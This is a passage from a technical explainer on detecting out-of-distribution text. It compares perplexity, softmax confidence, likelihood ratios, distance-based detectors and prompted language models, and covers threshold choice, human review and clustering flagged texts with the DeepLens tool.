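| Semantic | HuffPost, 5 classes | HuffPost, 36 other classes | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Semantic | DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| Background | IMDB | Yelp | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| Background | Yelp | IMDB | 61.8 | 86.6 |
| Background | SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| Background | SNLI | MultiNLI | 75.6 | 96.7 |
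| Background | MultiNLI | RTE | 76.5 | 68.0 |

MSP outperformed perplexity on both semantic shifts, but perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. The exception was MultiNLI to RTE. MultiNLI covers ten genres, so a language model fine-tuned on it may have assigned higher probability to RTE's sentences.

Two pairs are little evidence for a general claim about semantic shift, but another experiment also supports it. As Arora and colleagues moved more HuffPost classes from the ID set to the OOD set, MSP improved more than perplexity. To test background shift in the same gradual way, they appended Wikipedia text to some SST-2 extracts and online comments to others. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the added passages grew from 25 to 200 words.

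Some of perplexity's best results may be partly due to the choice of datasets. It scored at least 96.9% on all four pairs that included SST-2, but 77.9% and 86.6% on the two pairs of full reviews. Averaging over tokens removes the direct effect of length, but SST-2's short extracts differ from full reviews in other ways, such as how much context each word has. Such effects can be large. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), one detector's AUROC for separating spam from ordinary text messages fell from 91.9% to 53.0% when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. That detector used a model's internal features instead of perplexity, but the same check would be useful for perplexity.

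### Spurious cues, small shifts and repetition

Arora and colleagues also tried both detectors on challenge datasets, which contain examples designed to exploit known weaknesses of classifiers. Most of these were for natural language inference, where the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. The ID texts come from MultiNLI in every row but the last. The values are AUROC in percent.

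| Challenge | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it (HANS) | 55.0 | 98.3 |
| "and true is true" added once to the hypothesis | 61.7 | 42.4 |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 51.6 | 19.6 |
| A word replaced by its antonym | 55.3 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 75.8 | 27.5 |
| Film reviews minimally edited to reverse their sentiment | 63.7 | 53.5 |

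MSP fails on HANS because a strong spurious cue makes the classifier confident in wrong answers. In ordinary training data, a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise often follows from it. A classifier that has learned this shortcut will confidently accept "The actor thanked the judge" as a consequence of "The judge thanked the actor". The language model, however, detected HANS easily because its sentences come from a few templates and have an unusual style.

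Small shifts are hard to detect with perplexity because it averages over all the tokens in a text, and one added phrase changes few of their probabilities. The edited film reviews pose the same problem, since swapping a few words can reverse a review's sentiment.

Repetition causes the worst failures, because language models assign high probability to repeated words. Suppose a text of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and someone adds 20 repetitive tokens with a perplexity of 1.25 on their own. The perplexity of the whole text falls to the square root of 20 × 1.25, which is 5, so the detector rates the text as more familiar even though a human reader would find it stranger. The antonym examples are repetitive too, because the hypothesis copies almost all of the premise. An AUROC of 4.5% means that in over 95% of pairs of one OOD and one ID text, the detector ranked the OOD text as more familiar.

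Someone could therefore pad foreign text with repetition to get it past a perplexity detector. Flagging unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high perplexity would catch some of this text but also cause more false alarms.

### Likelihood ratios and newer language models

Later researchers have tried to separate how foreign a text is from how hard it is to predict in general. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare two versions of the same language model, one before and one after fine-tuning on ID texts:

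s(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose fine-tuning on legal documents raises the probability of a new contract from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ but leaves a short recipe at 10⁻²⁰. The fine-tuned model still gives the recipe a higher probability because it is shorter. The ratio of the probability before fine-tuning to the probability after is 10⁻¹⁰ for the contract and 1 for the recipe, so the recipe correctly gets the higher OOD score.

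The method had performed worse than a rival method in an earlier study that used GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues got better results with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. With newsgroup posts as ID text and SST-2 as OOD text, the method reached an AUROC of 100% using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 0.8% for raw likelihood. This comparison exaggerates the gain over perplexity, because their raw likelihood was a total over tokens, not an average, and the newsgroup posts were much longer than the SST-2 texts.

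On CLINC150, a set of short requests to a dialogue system, the ratio scored 91.7%, while a detector that also used the class labels scored 98.2%. On spam text messages, raw likelihood beat the ratio, 96.0% to 86.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ratio works best when OOD texts are ordinary language, which the base model already predicts well. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, and both versions of the model assign these spellings low probability.

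Perplexity remains a reasonable baseline, but its results vary widely. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested it with a 160-million-parameter language model on five kinds of OOD text. The AUROC was 99.2% for Twitter posts but 48.3% for a collection called Reports. Perplexity's mean AUROC of 77.6% was the second highest of the five methods, behind the paper's own method at 86.7%. Recent work also uses models without fine-tuning. For example, *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) measures distances in their hidden features.

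### Choosing a threshold

Developers usually have plenty of ID texts but few or no examples of the OOD texts they will meet. They can set a threshold by scoring ID texts held out of training. With 1,000 such texts, a threshold that 50 of them exceed gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Liu and colleagues choose their threshold this way. The method fixes the share of ID texts the detector will flag, as long as new ID texts resemble the held-out ones, but it does not measure how many OOD texts the detector will miss.

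Researchers often report a detector's error rate at a fixed recall, which can be recall of OOD or of ID texts. Arora and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD texts and report the share of ID texts wrongly flagged. Liu and colleagues set it to accept 95% of ID texts and report the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted. Both call their mistakes false positives, so their figures look comparable even though they measure different errors.

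A detector with a higher AUROC may be worse at the chosen threshold. On DBPedia, MSP had a higher AUROC than perplexity, but perplexity raised fewer false alarms at 95% recall, flagging 78.3% of the in-distribution texts.

When OOD text is rare, false alarms can fill most of the flagged pile. Take again 10,000 texts of which 100 are OOD. A detector with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 20% flags 95 OOD texts and 1,980 ID texts, so only about 4.6% of the 2,075 flagged texts are OOD. In general:

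OOD share of flagged texts = (OOD share × recall) / (OOD share × recall + ID share × false-alarm rate)

The table repeats the calculation with false-alarm rates that Arora and colleagues measured at 95% recall.

| Detector and datasets | False-alarm rate | Texts flagged | OOD share of flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Yelp to SST-2 | 3.1% | 402 | 23.6% |
| Invented example | 20% | 2,075 | 4.6% |
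| Perplexity, IMDB to Yelp | 70.2% | 7,045 | 1.3% |
| MSP, IMDB to Yelp | 82.6% | 8,272 | 1.1% |

A random sample of the incoming texts would be 1% OOD, so in the last row the detector does barely better than random sampling. The 20% in the example is also optimistic for many real shifts. Perplexity stayed below 20% on six of the 12 background pairs, and MSP on none.

A developer can raise the threshold and accept more misses. If a stricter setting caught only 50 of the 100 OOD texts but flagged just 1% of the ID texts, the number of flagged texts would shrink to 149, a third of them OOD. That may be better for someone who wants to learn what new kinds of text are arriving, since a few examples of each kind can be enough, but it would be a poor choice if every missed text could do harm.

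Because AUROC doesn't reflect how rare OOD text is, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported a measure based on precision, the share of flagged texts that are OOD. A developer should calculate this measure on test data with a realistic share of OOD texts.

### Sending flagged texts to human reviewers

Baran and colleagues describe how a detector can fit into a document-processing platform. The classifier labels each incoming document, and the detector scores it. If the score is below a threshold, the platform uses the classifier's label; otherwise, a human expert examines the document. Lowering the threshold prevents more errors but automates less of the work.

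Review time depends heavily on how many texts the detector flags. At one minute per text, 2,075 texts take almost 35 hours to review, and the reviewer finds 95 OOD texts among them. Reviewing the false alarms can still be useful. With MSP, they are texts whose label the classifier was unsure about, so the classifier is more likely to have mislabeled them. On IMDB, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 82%. False alarms from perplexity may include more correctly labeled texts, because high perplexity shows only that the wording is unusual.

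Sending too many inputs to reviewers can defeat the purpose of the classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a medical classifier that declines every image from a new scanner. The classifier may be very accurate on the images it accepts, but it is of little use to a hospital that has just bought the scanner.

*Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a classifier to turn employers' descriptions of workplace injuries into standard codes for the worker's occupation, the type of injury and other details. The agency accepts a code automatically only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. In 2014, the first year, the classifier assigned 26% of occupation codes. By 2019, it assigned about 85% of all codes across six kinds.

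After COVID-19 arrived, the bureau sent every case in the 2020 survey that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, whatever the classifier's confidence. Staff could write this rule because they already knew which words to look for. The bureau later added COVID-19 cases to the training data, and the share coded automatically rose to about 92% for 2021 and 2022. It fell to 81% in 2023, after the bureau adopted a new version of its injury codes and could not convert all the old training labels cleanly.

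## Detectors based on distance in a model's representation

A detector can measure how far a text's hidden features lie from those of the training texts, without using the classifier's label or probability. This can reveal out-of-distribution (OOD) texts that maximum softmax probability (MSP) misses, because a text with very unusual features can still lie far from the boundary between two classes and so receive a high probability. The method also works with the hidden features of a language model, so a developer can use it without class labels.

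### Mahalanobis distance

Some hidden features vary much more than others. A difference of 2 means little in a feature that often varies by that much, but it is remarkable in one that hardly varies. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring each difference relative to the variation in the training data. Without class labels, the OOD score is:

s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the text's vector, μ is the average training vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The formula gives the squared distance, which ranks texts in the same order as the distance itself. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds up the results.

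Suppose a model has only two features, and its training texts are centred on (0, 0) with variances of 1 and 4. A text at (2, 0) scores 2²/1 + 0²/4 = 4. A text at (0, 2) scores 0²/1 + 2²/4 = 1. Both are 2 units from the centre, but the text at (2, 0) is more unusual because the training texts vary less in that direction.

The covariance matrix also helps detect unusual combinations of feature values. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, they usually rise and fall together. A text at (1, 1) then scores 1.1, while a text at (1, −1) scores 10, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

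The correction can make a large difference with real text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared the embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Plain distance from the centre of the safe texts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 73.3%, while Mahalanobis distance achieved 94.4%.

If the training texts have labels, the detector can calculate a centre μ_c for each class c and use the distance to the nearest one:

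s(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_class⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ_class describes how texts vary around the centre of their own class. Labels help when the classes are far apart. Suppose two equally common classes have centres at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), with a variance of 1 around each. A text at (0, 0) resembles neither class, but it lies at the centre of the data as a whole, so the version without labels gives it a score of 0. A typical text at (5, 0) gets 0.96 and is wrongly ranked as more unusual. With labels, the text at (0, 0) scores 25 and the typical text scores 0.

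### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector solves the same problem without labels. Its OOD score is the distance from a text to its k-th closest training text, where k might be 10. A text at (0, 0) in the example gets a high score because hardly any training texts are near it. The detector makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it must store the training vectors and search them for every new text.

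Both kinds of distance work best when the new text comes from a clearly different domain. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls such inputs far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs, which come from the training domain but belong to an unseen class, are harder to detect because their features tend to stay close to those of the training data.

### Frozen models

Developers used to fine-tune a language model on the in-distribution (ID) texts before measuring distances. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) instead used a pretrained model without fine-tuning it, and found that this detected text from another domain almost perfectly and better than the fine-tuned versions did. With newsgroup posts as ID text, the pretrained model reached an AUROC of 100% for SST-2 and 99.0% for IMDB, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues reproduce from the paper.

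Ganguly and colleagues explain that a pretrained model tends to place texts from one domain in a single cluster. Fine-tuning splits this cluster into separate classes, and OOD texts can fall into the gaps between them. Fine-tuning also does little to preserve features, such as genre, that don't help the model choose a label.

Barkley and colleagues tested how much the choice of detector matters when the model is frozen (not fine-tuned) and the detector has no labels. They tested 59 combinations of model and task, 51 with images and eight with text. For text, they used the older language model BERT and three sizes of the newer Qwen3, and represented each text by the average of its token vectors.

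One of their two detectors was Mahalanobis distance without labels, which describes all the training vectors with a single centre and covariance matrix. The other, ReSCOPED, examines the local shape of the data around each text. It uses a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. In doing so, the network learns the slope g(z), which shows in which direction training vectors become more common and how steeply. ReSCOPED compares this slope with the curvature κ(z):

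T(z) = ‖g(z)‖² / κ(z)

For data with a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, g(z) is −z and κ(z) is d, so T is the squared distance from the centre divided by d. With 100 dimensions, nearly all training vectors lie about 10 units from the centre, where T is 1. A vector 20 units away has a T of 4, and a vector at the centre has a T of 0. ReSCOPED gives a text a high OOD score if its T is rare among the training texts, so it would flag both vectors. Mahalanobis distance would give the vector at the centre the lowest score, although hardly any training vectors lie there.

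Barkley and colleagues used two text datasets. In CLINC150, the ID texts are requests with one of 150 known purposes, and the OOD texts are requests that fit none of them. For the other dataset, SST, the ID texts are film-review extracts, and the OOD texts come from other collections. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
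|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

With Mahalanobis distance, larger models helped on CLINC150, but on SST no Qwen3 model improved on BERT, which already did well. A developer who uses this detector and expects text from an entirely different source may therefore gain nothing from a larger model. ReSCOPED did better with Qwen3-4B than with BERT, by 8.5 points on CLINC150 and 14.7 on SST.

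The choice of detector mattered less with larger Qwen3 models. On SST, the gap between Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED shrank from 17.5 points with the smallest model to 0.2 with the largest. Barkley and colleagues found a similar pattern with images, but their evidence from text covers only two datasets, two detectors and one family of recent models. ReSCOPED did not beat Mahalanobis distance with any Qwen3 model, so the text results mainly favour the simpler detector.

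Labels may still be useful. The label-based detector that beat the likelihood ratio on CLINC150 also used Mahalanobis distance. It scored 98.2%, well above the 90.3% in the table, though the two set-ups differed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it benefited from the dataset's 150 classes. On SNIPS, where they used only five classes of requests as ID text, it scored 97.8%, below the 99.3% of their label-free method.

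### Screening requests before a language model answers

A language model processes the whole prompt before it starts to write, and this stage, called prefill, produces the hidden features that a detector needs. Barkley and colleagues propose checking them right after prefill, so that a system can decline an out-of-distribution request or send it elsewhere before generating an answer. With Qwen3-4B on a single consumer graphics card, ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds per check. Mahalanobis distance is simpler than ReSCOPED because it needs no second network.

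In the demonstration, a request was scored after each token, with the threshold set at the 99th percentile of ID scores. Scores from the first few tokens were unstable, and the ID request's score fell below the threshold only as more tokens arrived. A gate should therefore wait for most of the request before rejecting it.

Choosing the threshold also requires care because OOD requests may be rare. Mahalanobis distance with Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 90.3% on CLINC150, but its area under the precision-recall curve for OOD requests, which summarizes precision across thresholds, was 68.3%.

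### Averaging hides unusual tokens

The average of a text's token vectors can be typical of ID texts even when the individual vectors are not. *AP-OOD* illustrates this with texts of two tokens each. In the ID texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In the OOD texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0), so a detector cannot separate them by measuring the distance between averages.

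The AP-OOD detector replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns several directions w and gives more weight to tokens that point strongly in each direction:

weight of token i = e^(β w·z_i) / (e^(β w·z₁) + … + e^(β w·z_N))

Suppose w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In an ID text, the products w·z are 2 and −2, so the weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the weighted average is 1.93. In an OOD text, both products are 0, so the average is 0. The detector pools the tokens of the whole training set in the same way, which also gives 1.93. The squared difference from this training average is 0 for the ID text and about 3.7 for the OOD text. If β is 0, all tokens get equal weight, and with enough directions the method becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

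The main test used a news summarization model trained on BBC articles. The table shows how well four detectors that use the model's representation of its input separated these articles from other texts. Values are AUROC in percent. Deep SVDD is a detector that learns to map ID texts close to a single point.

| OOD texts | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
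| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 54.3 | 69.0 | 75.8 | 97.5 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 73.8 | 86.4 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Reddit posts | 94.5 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Casual dialogues | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

All four detectors easily flagged Reddit posts and dialogues. The weighting made a large difference for CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are also news. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the BBC articles, Mahalanobis distance accepted 92.2% of those articles and AP-OOD accepted 12.9% of them. The choice of detector can therefore still matter a great deal, at least for a model of this age and size.

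The gain was much smaller for a model that translates English into French. Averaged over eight kinds of OOD text, AP-OOD reached an AUROC of 74.8% on the model's inputs, compared with 71.0% for both Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. At the same 95% setting, AP-OOD still missed about three quarters of the OOD texts.

### Comparing two language models

The likelihood ratio from Zhang and colleagues, which compares a text's probability before and after fine-tuning, doesn't measure distance. Its justification comes from statistics. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test for a given rate of false alarms flags the texts with the highest values of this ratio:

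p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Here p_in is the distribution of ID texts, which the fine-tuned model estimates, and p_out is the unknown distribution of the OOD texts that will arrive. Zhang and colleagues use the base model in place of p_out, which in effect assumes that OOD texts are ordinary language. Using only the probability under the fine-tuned model in effect assumes that every possible string of characters is equally likely under p_out.

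A better estimate of p_out can greatly improve the results. On spam text messages, Zhang and colleagues raised the ratio's AUROC from 86.6% to 100% by fine-tuning the base model on examples of spam. But the fine-tuned method was recognizing a known kind of text, which ordinary spam classifiers can also do, and several of them scored above 98%.

Short questions contain little text for computing the ratio, so Zhang and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model answer each question and scored the answer. A model fine-tuned on mathematics, for instance, may answer a factual question with pointless arithmetic. With competition mathematics problems as ID text and general reading-comprehension questions as OOD text, the ratio had an AUROC of 21.4% for the question alone and 73.9% for the answer given the question.

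When the model was fine-tuned on law and tested on the same OOD questions, the ratio for the answer given the question fell to 39.2%, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 90.8%. Only the ratio for the answer alone beat guessing in every test. A developer without examples of OOD questions would have trouble choosing a version.

### Asking a language model directly

A developer can also describe the task to a language model and ask whether a text fits it. *Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt that lists the known categories and instructs the model to answer "none" if the text fits none of them. The model must also give a short explanation and a confidence score, and treat uncertain cases as out-of-distribution.

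*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared a prompted Claude model with a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier on CLINC150. Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) requests, meaning those that fit no known purpose, and RoBERTa caught 58.1%. The two were about equally accurate on the other requests. Their F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, were 85.0% and 73.0%. These figures imply that about 84% of the requests Claude flagged were OOD, compared with 98% for RoBERTa. Part of the difference in recall therefore comes from how readily each model flags a request. Adjusting RoBERTa's threshold to flag more requests would catch more OOD ones but also produce more false alarms.

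Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. *AD-LLM* (2024) found that prompted language models often beat conventional detectors of unusual text, especially when the prompt named the kinds of unusual text to look for. Naming them requires knowing in advance what might arrive. *Text-ADBench* (2025) gave models with 7 and 8 billion parameters several normal examples and asked them to score new texts. Detectors based on embeddings did better on most datasets, but prompting did better on the IMDB and SST-2 film reviews. The paper attributes this to language models' grasp of sentiment, since differences in sentiment may not clearly separate the embeddings. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

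The wording of the prompt determines which shifts a language model can find. If the developer asks the model whether a restaurant review is positive, negative or neither, it should answer "positive" or "negative", and the developer would learn nothing about the new genre. A prompt that describes the training data as film reviews could reveal the new genre, but the developer has to decide in advance which properties of the data matter.

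### Unfamiliar features and foreign text

*Trust The Typical* treats harmful prompts as OOD text. Ganguly and colleagues built a detector from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It embeds each new text with three models and, for each model, calculates four measures of how the text's neighbourhood overlaps with that of the safe prompts. A second step learns which combinations of these 12 numbers are normal. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts in a collection called OffensEval, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best competing method flagged 75.2%.

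A detector could score well on these data without recognizing offensiveness, just by telling instructions from tweets, because the safe prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant and the offensive posts came from Twitter. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer wrongly refused prompts on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful. This is better evidence because a detector that flagged everything that looks risky would do badly on OR-Bench.

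Saghir compared harmful and harmless texts from the same source, which removes most differences in genre, and matched them for length. Each text was described by nine features that summarize how a language model's representation changes from layer to layer. On one collection of tweets, distance from the harmless texts gave an AUROC of 44.4%, which means it ranked the hateful tweets as slightly more normal than the others. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 64.4%, so the features did contain useful information.

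OOD texts can be closer to the training centre on average than ID texts, even when their own centre is farther away, if they vary less. A group's average squared distance from the training centre is the squared distance of its own centre plus its variance. Suppose ID texts are centred on the training centre with a variance of 1, so their average is 0 + 1 = 1. If OOD texts are centred 0.5 away with a variance of 0.25, their average is 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5. Saghir found this pattern in the hateful tweets and in ironic ones, but ten earlier evaluations with the same method produced five results above chance, five inconclusive ones and no clear reversal.

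Li and colleagues argue that such failures are unavoidable, because having unusual features is not the same as coming from a different distribution. The first of two causes they describe is that a classifier may never learn the features that distinguish out-of-distribution inputs. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

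Second, even if some features reveal an OOD input, the detector can't identify which ones. Li and colleagues used examples of OOD images to pick the most useful directions in the features of four image classifiers. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so they can't be chosen without knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

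Their experiments on distance use images, but a result in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) suggests that text has the same problem. When posts about Macintosh hardware were the unseen class in a newsgroup collection, detectors given no OOD examples scored between 51% and 60%. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples, using signals from the same model, reached 88.2%.

### Replies to the objection

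Balachandran also found that a faulty test can make a detector look worse than it is. In one benchmark of scanned documents, memos served as the OOD class even though both the model and the detector had been trained on memos. Mahalanobis distance scored 55.5%. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the score rose to 93.7%. Errors like this explain some poor results, but not the result on hardware posts, a class that was absent from training.

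Better models may also help, and the CLINC150 results from Barkley and colleagues support this. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on more varied data generally helps. But a linear classifier trained on their largest image model's features for both ID and OOD examples still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult dataset. A detector based on distances between those features could not be expected to close that gap.

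A developer can also supply examples of OOD text, as Zhang and colleagues did with spam. AP-OOD accepts such examples, and it improved as their number grew. But a detector is least needed for text that a developer can anticipate, and Li and colleagues object that supplying examples works only if they resemble what arrives later. They trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then flagged bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice.

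The objection is less serious for some background shifts. If a sentiment classifier produces the same features for film and book reviews, distance can't reveal the change of genre, but the classifier will probably label the book reviews just as well. Li and colleagues point out that developers often want this robustness. Unseen classes are a worse problem, because a classifier that can't tell dogs from cats will label every dog wrongly and the detector will give no warning.

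Li and colleagues are therefore right that a text at a small distance may be unfamiliar, and that the classifier may label a distant text correctly. Distance is still useful for deciding which texts a person should read first, because a detector only has to place enough out-of-distribution texts near the top of the list. The results on CLINC150 and the news articles show that it often can.

### What the score leaves out

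Even a perfect detector would return only a list of texts ranked by score. The score measures how far a text is from the training data but not in which direction. In the first example, with variances of 1 and 4, texts at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) lie on opposite sides of the training data, but both score 4 and would appear next to each other in the list.

A developer could check which hidden features contributed most to a score, but a single feature rarely has a meaning a person can name. If 200 texts exceed the threshold, the developer can't tell from the scores whether the texts cover one new subject or fifty.

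## Grouping flagged texts so that a person can name them

A list of 200 flagged texts is much easier to judge when similar texts are grouped together. If 150 of them are match reports, a developer can read five of those and have a good idea of what most of the list contains. DeepLens groups texts this way. Song and colleagues designed it for developers who know machine learning but may never have dealt with out-of-distribution (OOD) text.

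Song and colleagues based the design on five needs found in earlier studies. Developers wanted automatic detection, comparison with in-distribution (ID) data, reasons why an item looks foreign, a way to sort items into types, and a way to move between an overview and single items. Most of these studies were about images, time series or business records. Song and colleagues assumed that people who work with text have the same needs and also need help with reading, because a text takes longer to take in than a picture.

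### The screen, in order of use

Song and colleagues explain the system through a fictional developer, Alice, whose classifier sorts articles into information technology and fundamental science. It labels 94% of its training texts correctly but does much worse after deployment. A detector flags 400 of the new articles, or 49%.

Alice starts with the Distribution View, where she sets the threshold with a slider. DeepLens suggests a value. Two grids of small icons show what share of the training texts and what share of the new texts score above the threshold, and a chart compares the two groups' scores.

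The score is 1 − MSP from the classifier Alice is monitoring, so DeepLens can miss background shifts. A developer could replace MSP with another detector, because the grouping doesn't depend on how the score is computed.

The Instance View contains two lists, one of flagged texts and one of texts below the threshold. Each row gives a text, its predicted label, its cluster and its score. The flagged list starts with the highest scores and the other list with the lowest, so the doubtful cases near the threshold are at the bottom of both. Alice can search, filter and sort the lists, but reading 400 long articles would take too long.

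Alice therefore turns to the Cluster View, a scatter plot in which each point is a text and each colour a cluster. Clusters 1 and 2 contain many flagged articles, while clusters 0 and 3 contain few. When she selects cluster 1, the lists show only its articles, and a word cloud shows its most frequent words, including "players", "game" and "team". She guesses that the new subject is sport.

To check, Alice opens one of the articles in the Highlighting View, which uses a language model's activations to choose which words to mark. The marked words include "defensive" and "power play". In an article that the detector accepted as fundamental science, the view marks "medical" and "treat". After opening a few more articles from the cluster, she concludes that sport is missing from her training data.

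This example is easy because sport has a distinctive vocabulary and the cluster contains only texts about sport. Song and colleagues released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it, so developers can try harder cases on their own data.

### From hidden features to clusters

DeepLens forms the clusters in five steps:

1. It passes every new text through the monitored classifier and saves the hidden features.
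2. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each vector to 128 numbers.
3. An algorithm called K-means groups the texts, once for each number of clusters up to 200.
4. DeepLens keeps the grouping with the highest silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are.
5. It removes common words such as "the" and "of" and displays the ten most frequent remaining words of each cluster.

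PCA replaces the original features with weighted sums of them, called components. As *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* explains, the first component varies most across the data, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In the earlier example of two features with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the first component is their sum, divided by √2 to preserve distances. Its variance is 1.8, or 90% of the total of 2. The second component, based on their difference, has the remaining 0.2. Keeping only the first component halves the number of values and loses 10% of the variation.

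Dropping that tenth can hide an unusual text. A text at (1, −1) has a high Mahalanobis distance, but its first component is 0, so it appears in the middle of the data. DeepLens reduces this risk by keeping 128 components and fitting them to the new texts. If hundreds of new texts share an unusual combination of features, they add to the variation that PCA preserves, but a handful may add too little for PCA to keep that combination.

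The scatter plot uses only the first three components, so two clusters can overlap on the screen even though they are far apart in the 128 dimensions that K-means uses.

### K-means and the silhouette score

K-means divides texts into K clusters, where the user or the software chooses K in advance. The *Clustering* guide for scikit-learn, a software library that DeepLens uses, describes the procedure. The algorithm picks K starting points as cluster centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its texts and reassigns the texts, repeating these steps until the centres stop moving.

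Suppose four texts have a single feature with values of 1, 2, 9 and 10, and K-means starts with centres at 1 and 2. It assigns the text at 1 to the first centre and the other three to the second, then moves the second centre to their average, 7. The text at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and after that nothing changes.

K-means tries to minimize the sum of squared distances between the texts and their centres. In the example, this sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1. It can't be used to choose K, because it keeps falling as clusters are added and reaches 0 when every text has its own. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced a score that doesn't have this problem. For each text, it is:

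silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the text's average distance to the other texts in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster. For the text at 2, a is 1 and b is the average of 7 and 8, or 7.5, so its silhouette is (7.5 − 1) / 7.5 = 0.87. The average over all four texts is also 0.87. If K-means made three clusters, with the texts at 1 and 2 each alone in a cluster, the average would fall to 0.43 because such a text scores 0, so DeepLens would choose two clusters.

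The best value of scikit-learn's *silhouette_score* is 1. Values near 0 indicate overlapping clusters, and a negative value usually means that a text is in the wrong cluster. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so DeepLens always splits the new texts into at least two groups, even if they are all alike.

### One cluster, several types

The grouping with the best silhouette score isn't always the one a person would choose. Suppose restaurant reviews lie at 0 and 1, garage reviews at 4 and 5, and film reviews at 20 and 21. The average silhouette is 0.81 with three clusters but 0.87 with two, because the film reviews are so far from the rest. DeepLens would therefore put the restaurants and garages in one cluster, and a developer who read only a few of its texts might miss one of the two types.

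K-means works best when clusters are round and similar in size, so ten parking notices among a thousand restaurant reviews may not get their own cluster. The result can also depend on the starting points, so software often runs the algorithm several times. An older version of scikit-learn's documentation, *unsupervised learning*, warns that there is "absolutely no guarantee of recovering a ground truth".

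Texts that belong to no type can blur a cluster further, because K-means assigns every text to some cluster. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) compared clustering methods on conversations with a bank, in which 2,325 utterances expressed none of the purposes of interest. The version with K-means identified 251 of these (11%). The version with spectral clustering, which groups texts through a network of their similarities, identified 838 (36%) and left the rest mixed in with the other utterances.

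A developer with some labeled texts can measure how mixed the clusters are. *DeformAr* (2025), which presents a visual tool for evaluating models that find names in text, reports two such measures, homogeneity and completeness, for different values of K. Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains only one class, and completeness is high when all texts of a class are in the same cluster. The cluster of restaurants and garages has perfect completeness but poor homogeneity.

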